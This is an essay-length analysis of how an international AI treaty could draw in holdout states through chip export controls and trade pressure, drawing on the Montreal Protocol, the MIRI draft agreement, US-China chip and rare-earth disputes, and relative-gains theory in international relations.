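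Trade threats cannot explain why the United States joined the treaty. It had the most to give up, but the treaty cost it little. The American government estimated that preventing skin cancer alone made controls worthwhile. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

Money seems to have mattered more than the trade rules for China and India. Both stayed out at first, although the trade rules in Article 4 had been in the treaty from the start. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of poorer countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade rules may also have influenced them, because the export ban was due in 1993. Fear of losing markets is a more plausible motive for South Korea, which also joined in 1992 and had a growing trade in appliances and cars.

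Nearly everyone joined, so the parties rarely had to use the bans against anyone for long. The threat of the bans may have brought countries in, but cheap substitutes and generous aid may have done so too. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits a combination of measures that includes credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett similarly argued that to persuade India to give up coal, other countries could pay the extra cost of a cleaner technology, but would also need a way to punish a refusal.

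In the tipping example, substitutes and aid lower the cost of joining, and trade bans raise the cost of staying out. If a fund paid $10 billion of each country's $15 billion cost, joining would break even with five other members instead of six. Without a trade ban, the remaining $5 billion would still keep every country out. Most likely, the trade rules helped a good deal but had only a small cost to offset.

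An AI treaty would lack one of these advantages, because companies have no cheap substitute for a large training run. Most countries would still give up little by joining, since they have no frontier programme to restrict. They might join in return for access to existing models and some help with regulation. The hardest countries to bring in are those that hope to build frontier AI themselves.

### Certifying countries

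*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early plan to apply these ideas to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it had adopted the minimum safety standards in its own law and could enforce them. International bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering already assess national authorities in this way.

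Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and would not sell such a country specialised chips or other AI inputs.

The import rule would be difficult to enforce. A car designed with the help of an unlicensed model contains no sign of the model's use, so customs officers would face a harder version of the problem that the Montreal parties failed to solve for circuit boards. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export rule is more promising because officials can at least count chips.

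In a stronger version of the proposal, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator, but here a government that failed to enforce the rules would risk losing its own certification. If a key market left, however, others might drop the requirement in turn, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

This plan makes fairly modest demands on sovereignty. National regulators would continue to inspect their own companies, and the organisation would judge only whether the national system worked. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them, which would save them the expense of building an agency. But the plan covers only civilian AI, so a country could hold a certificate while its army trained a dangerous model.

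### What the MIRI draft would deny outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft of November 2025, relies much more on chips. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

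Article I allows only parties to own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop the development of superintelligence in non-party states.

Article V lets parties keep their chips but gives them 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites that inspectors can visit.

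Article VI, paragraph 4 controls sales. Parties can normally sell AI chips to one another, but a sale to a non-party "has a presumption of denial". The same presumption applies to the machines that make AI chips. Even between parties, a sale of those machines needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because chips last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. They particularly fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

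Article VI, paragraph 5 extends the controls to other advanced chips, including many that have nothing to do with AI. Parties may sell these chips and the equipment for making them to outsiders only with authorisation and tracking. A country that stayed out could therefore have trouble supplying its phone or car makers, as well as its AI laboratories.

Article XV covers countries that leave. A party must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The requirement would address the risk that a state stockpiles chips lawfully and then withdraws. It also makes the right to leave far less valuable than in most treaties. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a precedent for it.

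The draft leaves outsiders some access to AI. A company in a non-party state could still rent computing power in a party's data centre, where inspectors would check that it was not training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could end these rentals too, or cut off access to finished models, if they needed more pressure. Other articles of the draft allow military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

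Articles I and VI of the draft contain no exemption for a country that complies without signing, like the one Colombia received under the Montreal Protocol. This may be because a country can cut its CFC use on its own and prove it with data, whereas other states would trust its claims about AI only after inspecting its chips. But a government that would accept inspection while refusing to join might reasonably object to losing its supply.

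### Why it matters who joins

In the tipping example all ten countries were equally important as trading partners, so only the number of members mattered. The chip industry is much more concentrated. According to Scher and colleagues, in 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and TSMC in Taiwan made around 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominated production of the special memory that AI chips need.

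If 150 countries without a chip industry signed an AI treaty, a country that stayed out could buy as many chips as before. But if only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan refused to supply that country, it would have great difficulty getting advanced chips anywhere. Making these chips requires every stage of the supply chain, so a supplier that controls only one stage can block production.

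Denying chips also differs from a tariff, which makes staying out expensive but which a rich government can still choose to pay. Without chips, a government cannot easily do what the treaty forbids, whatever it is willing to pay. Chip controls are therefore useful against leakage even if they never persuade anyone to join.

The effect would be temporary. An outsider keeps the chips it already has, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power needed for a dangerous model would have enough in a little over two years. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as chips.

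Concentration also causes a diplomatic problem, because the most important supplier is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

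The institute's later draft gives the key countries more control than its earlier one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of fifteen that took most decisions by majority vote, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries. The later draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Smaller countries lose influence, and they may object that the treaty can cut off their chips but gives them no vote on its terms.

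China's membership matters for controlling the supply of AI chips as well as for restraining its own AI development. In 2025 it already had a domestic industry that produced some notable AI chips. If China joined, other countries outside the treaty would have almost no one left to buy from. Otherwise it could sell them chips, and each sale would weaken the treaty's main incentive to join.

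## Can trade measures work, and be justified, against a great power?

A government that appeals to sovereignty is claiming the right not to join a treaty. If the treaty's members cut off its supply of chips until it joins, they appear to take away that right. This problem hardly arose under the Montreal Protocol, because most holdouts were willing to join once somebody paid their costs. It would be serious if the holdout were China or the United States, and either country might also hurt the members badly enough to make them restore the supply.

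### Offers, threats and force

Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, sorts compromises of sovereignty by whether they leave anyone worse off and whether each side's behaviour depends on the other's.

| | Behaviour depends on the other side | Behaviour does not depend on the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is worse off | Contract | Convention |
| Somebody is worse off | Coercion | Imposition |

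A limit that binds Washington only while it binds Beijing would be a contract. A human rights accord is a convention, because each government's promise holds whatever the others do. Coercion includes credible threats and unilateral moves that weaken the target's bargaining position. The target may still be able to resist coercion, but it cannot resist an imposition. The treaty that opened the Kiel Canal was close to an imposition.

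Krasner holds that a state's legal sovereignty is consistent with any agreement "provided that the state is not coerced". Defenders of a limit can therefore call signing it an exercise of sovereignty only if the government was free to refuse.

The right baseline for "worse off" is not obvious. One could use the target's position before the threat, but many philosophers use what the target was entitled to. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating in return for a favour. This is an offer if the baseline is a normal day, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is entitled to. Conversely, if an aunt has paid her adult nephew's rent for years and says she will stop unless he gives up gambling, stopping would leave him worse off than before but not worse off than he was entitled to be.

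Suppose treaty members share safety tools and new models only with one another. An outsider keeps everything it had, and it was never entitled to other countries' inventions. Membership is therefore an offer, whether we compare it with what the outsider had before or with what it was entitled to, and a country that accepts the offer enters a contract.

Cutting off existing trade is harder to classify. An outsider that has bought American chips for years is worse off than before if the sales stop, so a threat to stop them counts as coercion in Krasner's scheme. But the outsider's entitlement to the chips depends partly on how it uses them. Nobody has to sell petrol to a neighbour who drives drunk through the village, and a state likewise need not supply laboratories whose work might kill its citizens. This argument applies well to AI chips, but it is weaker for the chips in phones and cars,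 which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also put under licence, and it does not apply to food or medicine.

The argument also assumes that both sides see the danger. A government that thinks its AI programme is harmless will regard the comparison with drunk driving as a pretext for holding the programme back.

A threat of force fails both tests, because the UN Charter entitles every state to be free from such threats unless they are made in self-defence or the Security Council has authorised force. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force is void. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too. Richer countries resisted, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such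 pressure.

### What does the law permit?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. So a common limit could not bind a country that refused to join. But the members could agree on what to sell to that country, unless they had already promised it the trade.

In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice considered economic pressure by the United States, which had ended its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and finally imposed a full trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention, because a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit. It did find that the embargo broke a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries, and it condemned the United States for arming and training rebels against Nicaragua's government. Under this judgment, members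 of an AI treaty have wide freedom to stop trading with an outsider, but much less if they have signed trade agreements with it.

Most large economies have signed such an agreement by joining the WTO. In the WTO's Shrimp–Turtle case, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American law that banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles as American boats had to. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that conservation could justify such a ban, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas and given Caribbean fleets three years to adapt, while the Asian countries got four months. It had also required other countries to use essentially its own methods. The United States then offered to negotiate and agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective, and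 in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected a further complaint from Malaysia.

By analogy, members of an AI treaty should negotiate seriously with outsiders before penalising them, give similar countries similar deadlines, and accept other safeguards that work equally well. The last condition would be a problem for the institute's draft, because its chip rules have no exemption for a country that complies without signing. But trade law has a national-security exception, which governments would almost certainly invoke for AI chips, so the rulings are a better guide to what is fair than to what a court would enforce.

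### Throttling and pacing

A lawful threat may still fail. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that China will not agree to slow, or "pace", AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

The premise rules out the deal that many American officials would like best, in which both countries stop and the United States keeps its lead. If China would rather race than accept that deal, the United States can offer better terms or make racing less attractive. Throttling trade makes racing less attractive because, with fewer chips, China would expect to fall further behind. The article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which Washington lifts the pressure in return for Chinese restraint.

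The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so part of the threat would be to keep doing so. An American negotiator could describe lifting the restrictions as an offer, because China would get more chips than it does today. A Chinese negotiator could reply, like Nozick's slave, that China should never have faced the restrictions.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a gentler policy of selling China chips but adjusting their quality to keep "a fixed, favorable compute advantage" for the United States. This might be good commercial policy, but on Goldstein and Salib's premise it gives China little reason to accept a limit, because China would stay in second place permanently.

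The political scientist William Norris sets three conditions for economic pressure to work. The country applying it must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to grant. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of them. Several American chipmakers earned more in China than at home. Between 2017 and 2024 China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, yet total imports kept rising as firms moved sourcing to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. The United States was also, in effect, asking China to accept American dominance indefinitely.

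This verdict is too sweeping for AI chips. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that Chinese developers consistently say a shortage of these chips is the main thing holding them back, so they evidently cannot buy enough elsewhere. A mutual limit would also require less of China than accepting American dominance would. The first condition remains a difficulty, because China can do serious harm in return.

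An outsider's retaliation can defeat the members' threat to cut off trade by making it less believable. Suppose that accepting the limit would cost the outsider $300 billion a year and losing the members' trade would cost it $400 billion (both figures are invented). If the outsider is certain that the members will persist, it signs. If it thinks they will persist with probability *p*, refusing has an expected cost of *p* × $400 billion, so it signs only if *p* exceeds 75%. Its own embargo can therefore succeed without bankrupting the members, as long as it makes them seem more than 25% likely to give up.

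A country that signs a treaty under pressure may also be less likely to comply than one that signs willingly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. If that is right, throttling might produce a treaty that China tries to evade, and the United States would still depend on verification.

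### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of the world's refining at more than 90%. Some of these metals are critical for the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. According to Global Rift, the controls on foreign products copied a technique the United States has long used for semiconductors.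 Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and each government suspended its latest measure for a year. China kept the licences it had introduced in April.

The truce is good evidence that Chinese retaliation can make Washington give something up. But Washington gave up a rule that was only about a month old and kept its ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips, so it is uncertain whether China could have forced a larger concession.

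Phillips-Robins points out that Trump won the truce without offering any chips. Six weeks later, Trump agreed to sell China Nvidia's H200, apparently for nothing in return. The H200 belongs to an older generation but is about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip of the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review for eligible buyers. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* reports that by May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms.

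Phillips-Robins had recommended approving the chips in small batches, each after Beijing made progress on something Washington wanted, such as rare-earth shipments. The Commerce Department can limit the quantity a licence covers and revoke the licence later. Approving chips in batches would suit a treaty well, because China would have a continuing reason to comply. But the United States cannot take back chips already delivered, so each batch slightly weakens the threat to withhold the next.

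The two countries tested each other again in November 2026. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls, but only until 10 January. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as preserving part of the earlier deal. A week later the United States issued a rule barring Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, on the day Trump left for a trip during which he expected to meet Xi. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, calls the trade truce "fragile". China could have responded by restricting mineral exports, but on 24 November news emerged that it had extended a separate suspension of curbs on mineral exports to the United States until 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions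 suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

So fear of retaliation did not prevent a significant new chip control, and China's immediate response on minerals was mild. But the short extensions let Beijing reconsider every couple of months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, predicts that concern about Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or open trade. Washington would need more resolve than that to threaten to throttle China until it accepted a limit.

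### How long would chip leverage last?

Chip controls put pressure on China only while it cannot make enough good chips itself. Huawei, its leading chip designer, predicted in 2025 that it would not match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that, adjusted for performance, American firms would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

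Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030. Under loose controls, Chinese firms could rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under strict controls, Washington would block smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
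| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls raise the American advantage from five times to 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from three times to five times if it grows quickly. The value of the threat therefore depends heavily on how fast Chinese production grows, which Washington does not fully control.

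Worse, the threat may speed up Chinese production. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. If strict controls turned slow Chinese growth into fast growth, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold with or without them. But David Feith of the Hudson Institute credits the controls with leaving Chinese chips further behind. Both may be right, since the controls can widen the gap now and give China a stronger reason to close it later. Phillips-Robins notes that China's self-sufficiency policy long predates the restrictions, which weakens the claim that Washington could have avoided the problem by selling freely.

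China still has difficulty with the machines that print circuits on chips. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) writes that China's new immersion lithography tools are not ready for production, but American and allied companies speed up its progress by servicing equipment there. Washington could also threaten to stop this servicing, or offer to allow it.

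*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes two cases in which other countries got around American control of a technology. American controls on strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000, because researchers published the methods and anyone could copy the software. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. Chips are far harder to copy than encryption, so satellite navigation is the closer comparison. It suggests that a determined great power can free itself from dependence, but only at great expense and over many years.

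*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how long governments will remain able to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and bases the analysis on the kind of treaty the institute proposes. The paper gives no date by which governments will lose this ability. It finds no clear point of no return on any of the paths by which they could lose it, so they may recognise the threshold only after passing it.

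Barnett expects control over the production of new chips to last longer than control over chips already sold. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so production is likely to stay concentrated for some time. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places, and this may be effectively irreversible.

Better algorithms could end the leverage sooner than the institute's draft suggests. The institute estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is the slowest rate in the range that Barnett cites. At the fastest rate, a factor of 60 each year, an outsider with a tenth of the computing power needed for a dangerous model would have enough in about seven months instead of two years. The range is too wide to plan a long campaign of pressure with confidence, which favours negotiating while the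 leverage exists.

Even so, Barnett envisages an agreement between the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies, and does not propose forcing China to join. Economic pressure, or the threat of force, might then be enough to deal with the few states that still refused. This would be much easier than constraining China, because a small state could not buy chips from the other great power.

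### What if the United States refuses?

The United States may be more likely than China to stay outside a common limit, since it has rejected global governance of AI while China accepts it in principle. If China and most of America's allies agreed on a limit and the United States did not sign, they could refuse to supply some things it needs, including rare earths, Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip production and South Korean memory.

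This coalition would be hard to hold together. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the most advanced Dutch machines contain American parts. American data centres already hold most of the world's AI chips, so an embargo would slow their growth without stopping current work. China alone could cause serious damage by withholding rare earths. But the United States would be under pressure to restrict what many of its officials consider its most valuable technology, which is a much larger demand than suspending one rule.

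Reversing the roles also tests whether a defence of trade pressure is impartial. Many Americans who support restricting China's access to AI chips would call it blackmail if China withheld rare earths until the United States accepted a limit. They could fairly answer that AI chips are used directly in the dangerous activity, whereas most rare earths go into cars, turbines and other products. But then they should also accept that the Netherlands and Taiwan could justifiably stop supplying the US AI industry if the United States refused a reasonable limit.

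### States that did not write the rules

Smaller states, which have the least say, face the most pressure. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Washington chose these countries because it considers them more likely than most to let chips reach unauthorised buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that a qualifying American company in Malaysia can get without one.

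The rule has a reasonable purpose. Some Chinese companies have reportedly used banned chips through data centres in Malaysia, and a treaty would need similar controls to stop outsiders from training large models there. But in the Shrimp–Turtle case the Appellate Body objected to unequal treatment of countries in similar positions. An AI treaty that exempted data centres based on their owners' nationality rather than their safeguards would invite the same objection.

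These countries also cannot retaliate as China can. The fewer realistic alternatives they have, the closer pressure on them comes to what Krasner calls imposition. Trade measures are therefore most likely to succeed against states that have no frontier programme and so pose little danger themselves.

The countries that make the chips and chipmaking machines have a different complaint. Washington has pressed Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to restrict their own sales to China, at a cost to their companies. Phillips-Robins warns that when the United States itself sells H200 chips to China, these allies may ask why they should keep restricting their sales. Members of a treaty could likewise ask why they should comply if the two largest members granted each other exemptions.

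A fairer treaty could consult smaller states before setting chip rules and give them time to adapt. It could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for countries that comply without joining, and supply chips to any country that allowed inspections. Members would give up little safety by doing this.

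## When does fear of a rival's gains prevent agreement?

Verification, conditional promises and trade measures deal with the risk that some state will cheat or stay out. But a government may also refuse a treaty that it expects everyone to keep, because its rival would gain more. A state's absolute gain is what it gets compared with having no deal, and its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its rival.

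Realist political scientists hold that states must put their own security first because they have no government above them. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, wrote in 1979 that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" about any shared gain, because a state that gets two-thirds of it might use its extra share to damage or destroy the other.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, built a theory on this fear. The article criticised Keohane and others who had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Grieco claimed that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. The formula is

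U = V − k(W − V),

where U is the deal's overall value to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If V is 3 and W is 5, then U = 3 − 2*k*. The deal is worth 1 to a state with a *k* of 1, nothing at 1.5, and −1 at 2, so the state refuses once *k* exceeds 1.5. In general, when the rival gains more, the limit is V/(W − V). For Waltz's two-to-one division, it is 1.

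Grieco holds that *k*, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, is always above zero, even between allies. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on the theory, *k* is lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy. It is higher for a state in decline, or when a rival can easily turn its gains into military strength.

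The formula does not quite match Grieco's description of states as "defensive positionalists", which fear falling behind but need not want to get ahead. Suppose a policy lowers a state's payoff by 1 and its rival's by 3. With a *k* of 1, the formula gives −1 + 2 = 1, so the state would hurt itself to hurt its rival more. Grieco thinks only some states are like this. To describe the others, the formula should count only gaps that favour the rival.

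In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) found another mismatch, between the formula and the claim that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts although its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout counts this against the formula, but it seems better to keep the formula and drop the claim, since very few treaties benefit every party equally.

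Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state may hate its ally gaining more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The formula can allow for this if V and W include the losses that a deal prevents. Suppose the deal would leave the two states 3 and 5 better off than today, and having no deal would leave each 4 worse off. Then V is 7 and W is 9, and the state that gains less accepts at any *k* below 3.5, compared with 1.5 when the prevented losses are left out. A shared danger therefore makes agreement easier when it threatens both states equally. If having no deal would instead leave the rival 8 worse off, W rises to 13 and the limit on *k* falls to about 1.2, because the deal would now spare the rival the larger loss.

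Side payments can also save a deal. In the original example, with a *k* of 2, each unit the rival hands over adds 1 to the state's gain and narrows the gap by 2, so U rises by 5. A payment of only 0.2 brings U from −1 to zero, and a payment of 1 leaves both states with 4. Both states would accept an equal division of a positive total at any value of *k*. Grieco gives examples of such payments in his notes. Italy and Ireland received subsidies to join the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank to attract Norway into a Nordic economic union.

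By this reasoning, concern about relative gains prevents agreement only when the parties cannot divide the gains suitably or agree on their size. That may still be common, since nobody can easily measure military security or hand over a share of it.

### When only the difference counts

Even a perfectly equal deal becomes harder to reach when states care about the gap, because cheating would open one. In the extreme case, two states care only about the difference between their payoffs. Subtracting each state's payoff from the other's in the standard prisoner's dilemma gives this game:

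| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State restrains | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| State defects | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Joint restraint was worth 3 to each state and joint defection was worth 1, but now both are worth zero, so the states gain nothing from a treaty. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Joint restraint in the stag hunt also stops being attractive when each state cares only about how its payoff compares with its rival's. Both states get 5 from joint restraint, so the difference is zero, while a state that defects alone gets 3 more than its rival. Two governments that would happily have matched each other's restraint therefore both defect.

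Most governments presumably care about both absolute and relative gains. Under Grieco's formula, joint restraint in the stag hunt is still worth 5, because there is no gap, but defecting alone is worth 3 + 3*k*. Once *k* exceeds two-thirds, this is more than 5 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At lower values it remains a stag hunt, but restraining alone is worth −3*k*, so a state needs more confidence in its rival. Restraint is better only if the chance that the rival will restrain exceeds 1/3 + *k*. A state with a *k* of one-third must therefore be more than two-thirds sure of its rival, twice the level needed if it ignored the gap.

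In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to resume racing also becomes less effective. When *k* is 1, cheating brings an immediate payoff of 10 instead of 5, so the weight a state must put on the next round for cooperation to hold rises from 0.5 to about 0.78.

### Does it matter how many states there are?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but argued that it matters much less when there are more. To see why, suppose each state cares only about how its gain compares with the others' average gain, and only two states make a deal.

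| States in the world | Value to a state if both partners gain 3 | Value if it gains 3 and its partner gains 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.44 |

If there are only two states and each cares only about its gains relative to the other, an equal deal has no value to either, and an unequal deal harms the one that gains less. If a third state is outside the deal, both partners gain relative to it, so even the partner that gains less is willing to sign.

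This example assumes that every other state matters equally. If a state in a world of ten gives its partner 90% of the weight, the unequal deal is worth 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so two superpowers surrounded by small countries are still close to a world of two. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on them. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result still relied on two inaccurate assumptions. Snidal's reply gives little reassurance about two dominant rivals, since Snidal agrees that the problem is most serious between two states.

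### Can the rival turn its gain into force?

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why a state would care about the gap between its gains and a rival's. Earlier writers had mostly assumed either that states care about this gap or that they don't. In Powell's model, states care about their own absolute gains, but a rival may be able to use a lead to attack them. Whether they worry about relative gains depends on whether using force would be worthwhile.

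Suppose a deal gives a state 3 and its rival 5, and the lead of 2 would let the rival seize something worth 4 from the state. If the rival would lose 6 in the fighting, more than it would seize, it will not attack, and the state can safely accept its gain of 3. If the rival would lose only 2, it will attack, and the state will end up with 3 − 4 = −1, before counting its own losses in the fighting. In that case the state should refuse the deal, even though it does not care about the gap for its own sake.

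This means *k* has to be explained, as Miller emphasises in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Two governments with identical values may treat the same offer differently because one of them is easier to attack. Governments can therefore reduce the problem by making the use of force more damaging to the attacker or less likely to succeed, without having to care less about security.

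Miller goes further and argues that any good worth fighting over can be divided, so that more for one side always means less for the other. In 1993, for example, China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. Miller counts this as a relative loss for India, which had wanted more, regardless of any goodwill that followed. The argument is reasonable for land, but it does not fit dangers that two states share, such as an epidemic, because one state's safety does not come at the other's expense when both avoid it.

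Powell's condition may also be too narrow. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called the model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of concern about relative gains. One possible source is a stronger rival's ability to get its way without fighting. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models states whose arms also influence how they settle disputes. They can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only while neither prefers to attack. A state in this position has reason to fear a rival's lead even when war would be too costly for both.

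### Offence and defence

Whether a state gains from using force depends partly on technology and geography. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the seriousness of this problem depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

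| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders cannot tell the two apart | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors would | Rivals alarm each other, but both may still be secure |
| Outsiders can tell the two apart | Aggression may pay, but there is likely to be warning | Safest: states can defend themselves without threatening anyone |

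A state can tolerate a somewhat unequal deal when defenders have the advantage, because a rival would need a large lead for an attack to succeed. When attackers have the advantage, a small lead may be decisive. It also helps if states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because a treaty can then limit only the offensive ones.

Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence also matter, and they can be wrong. Bismarck's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s led European governments to expect that the next war would favour the attacker. In 1914 they rushed to mobilise, but defence had the advantage, and they spent years fighting over a few miles of trenches.

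Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states are worst off when attack has an intermediate advantage, whereas the usual view is that they are worse off the larger the advantage. At an intermediate level, states must spend heavily on arms to deter attacks, and the wars that still occur are larger and longer. When the advantage is very large, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less costly. If so, states might have the most to gain from arms control when the advantage is intermediate, even though they fear a rival's lead most when the advantage is very large.

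### The Washington ratio

On 6 February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It set eventual limits on the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battle cruisers, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio among the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would have been about 43% stronger than Japan's, slightly too weak to attack, and at 60% it would have been 67% stronger. The ten percentage points therefore seemed to determine whether Japan would be safe from attack. However, American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that it would accept 60% if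 it had to.

The United States and Britain made the lower figure easier to accept by agreeing not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its main base in Hawaii. Lieshout cites the economist Kenneth Boulding's rule, "the further, the weaker". The promise on bases helped the defender, in line with Jervis's theory.

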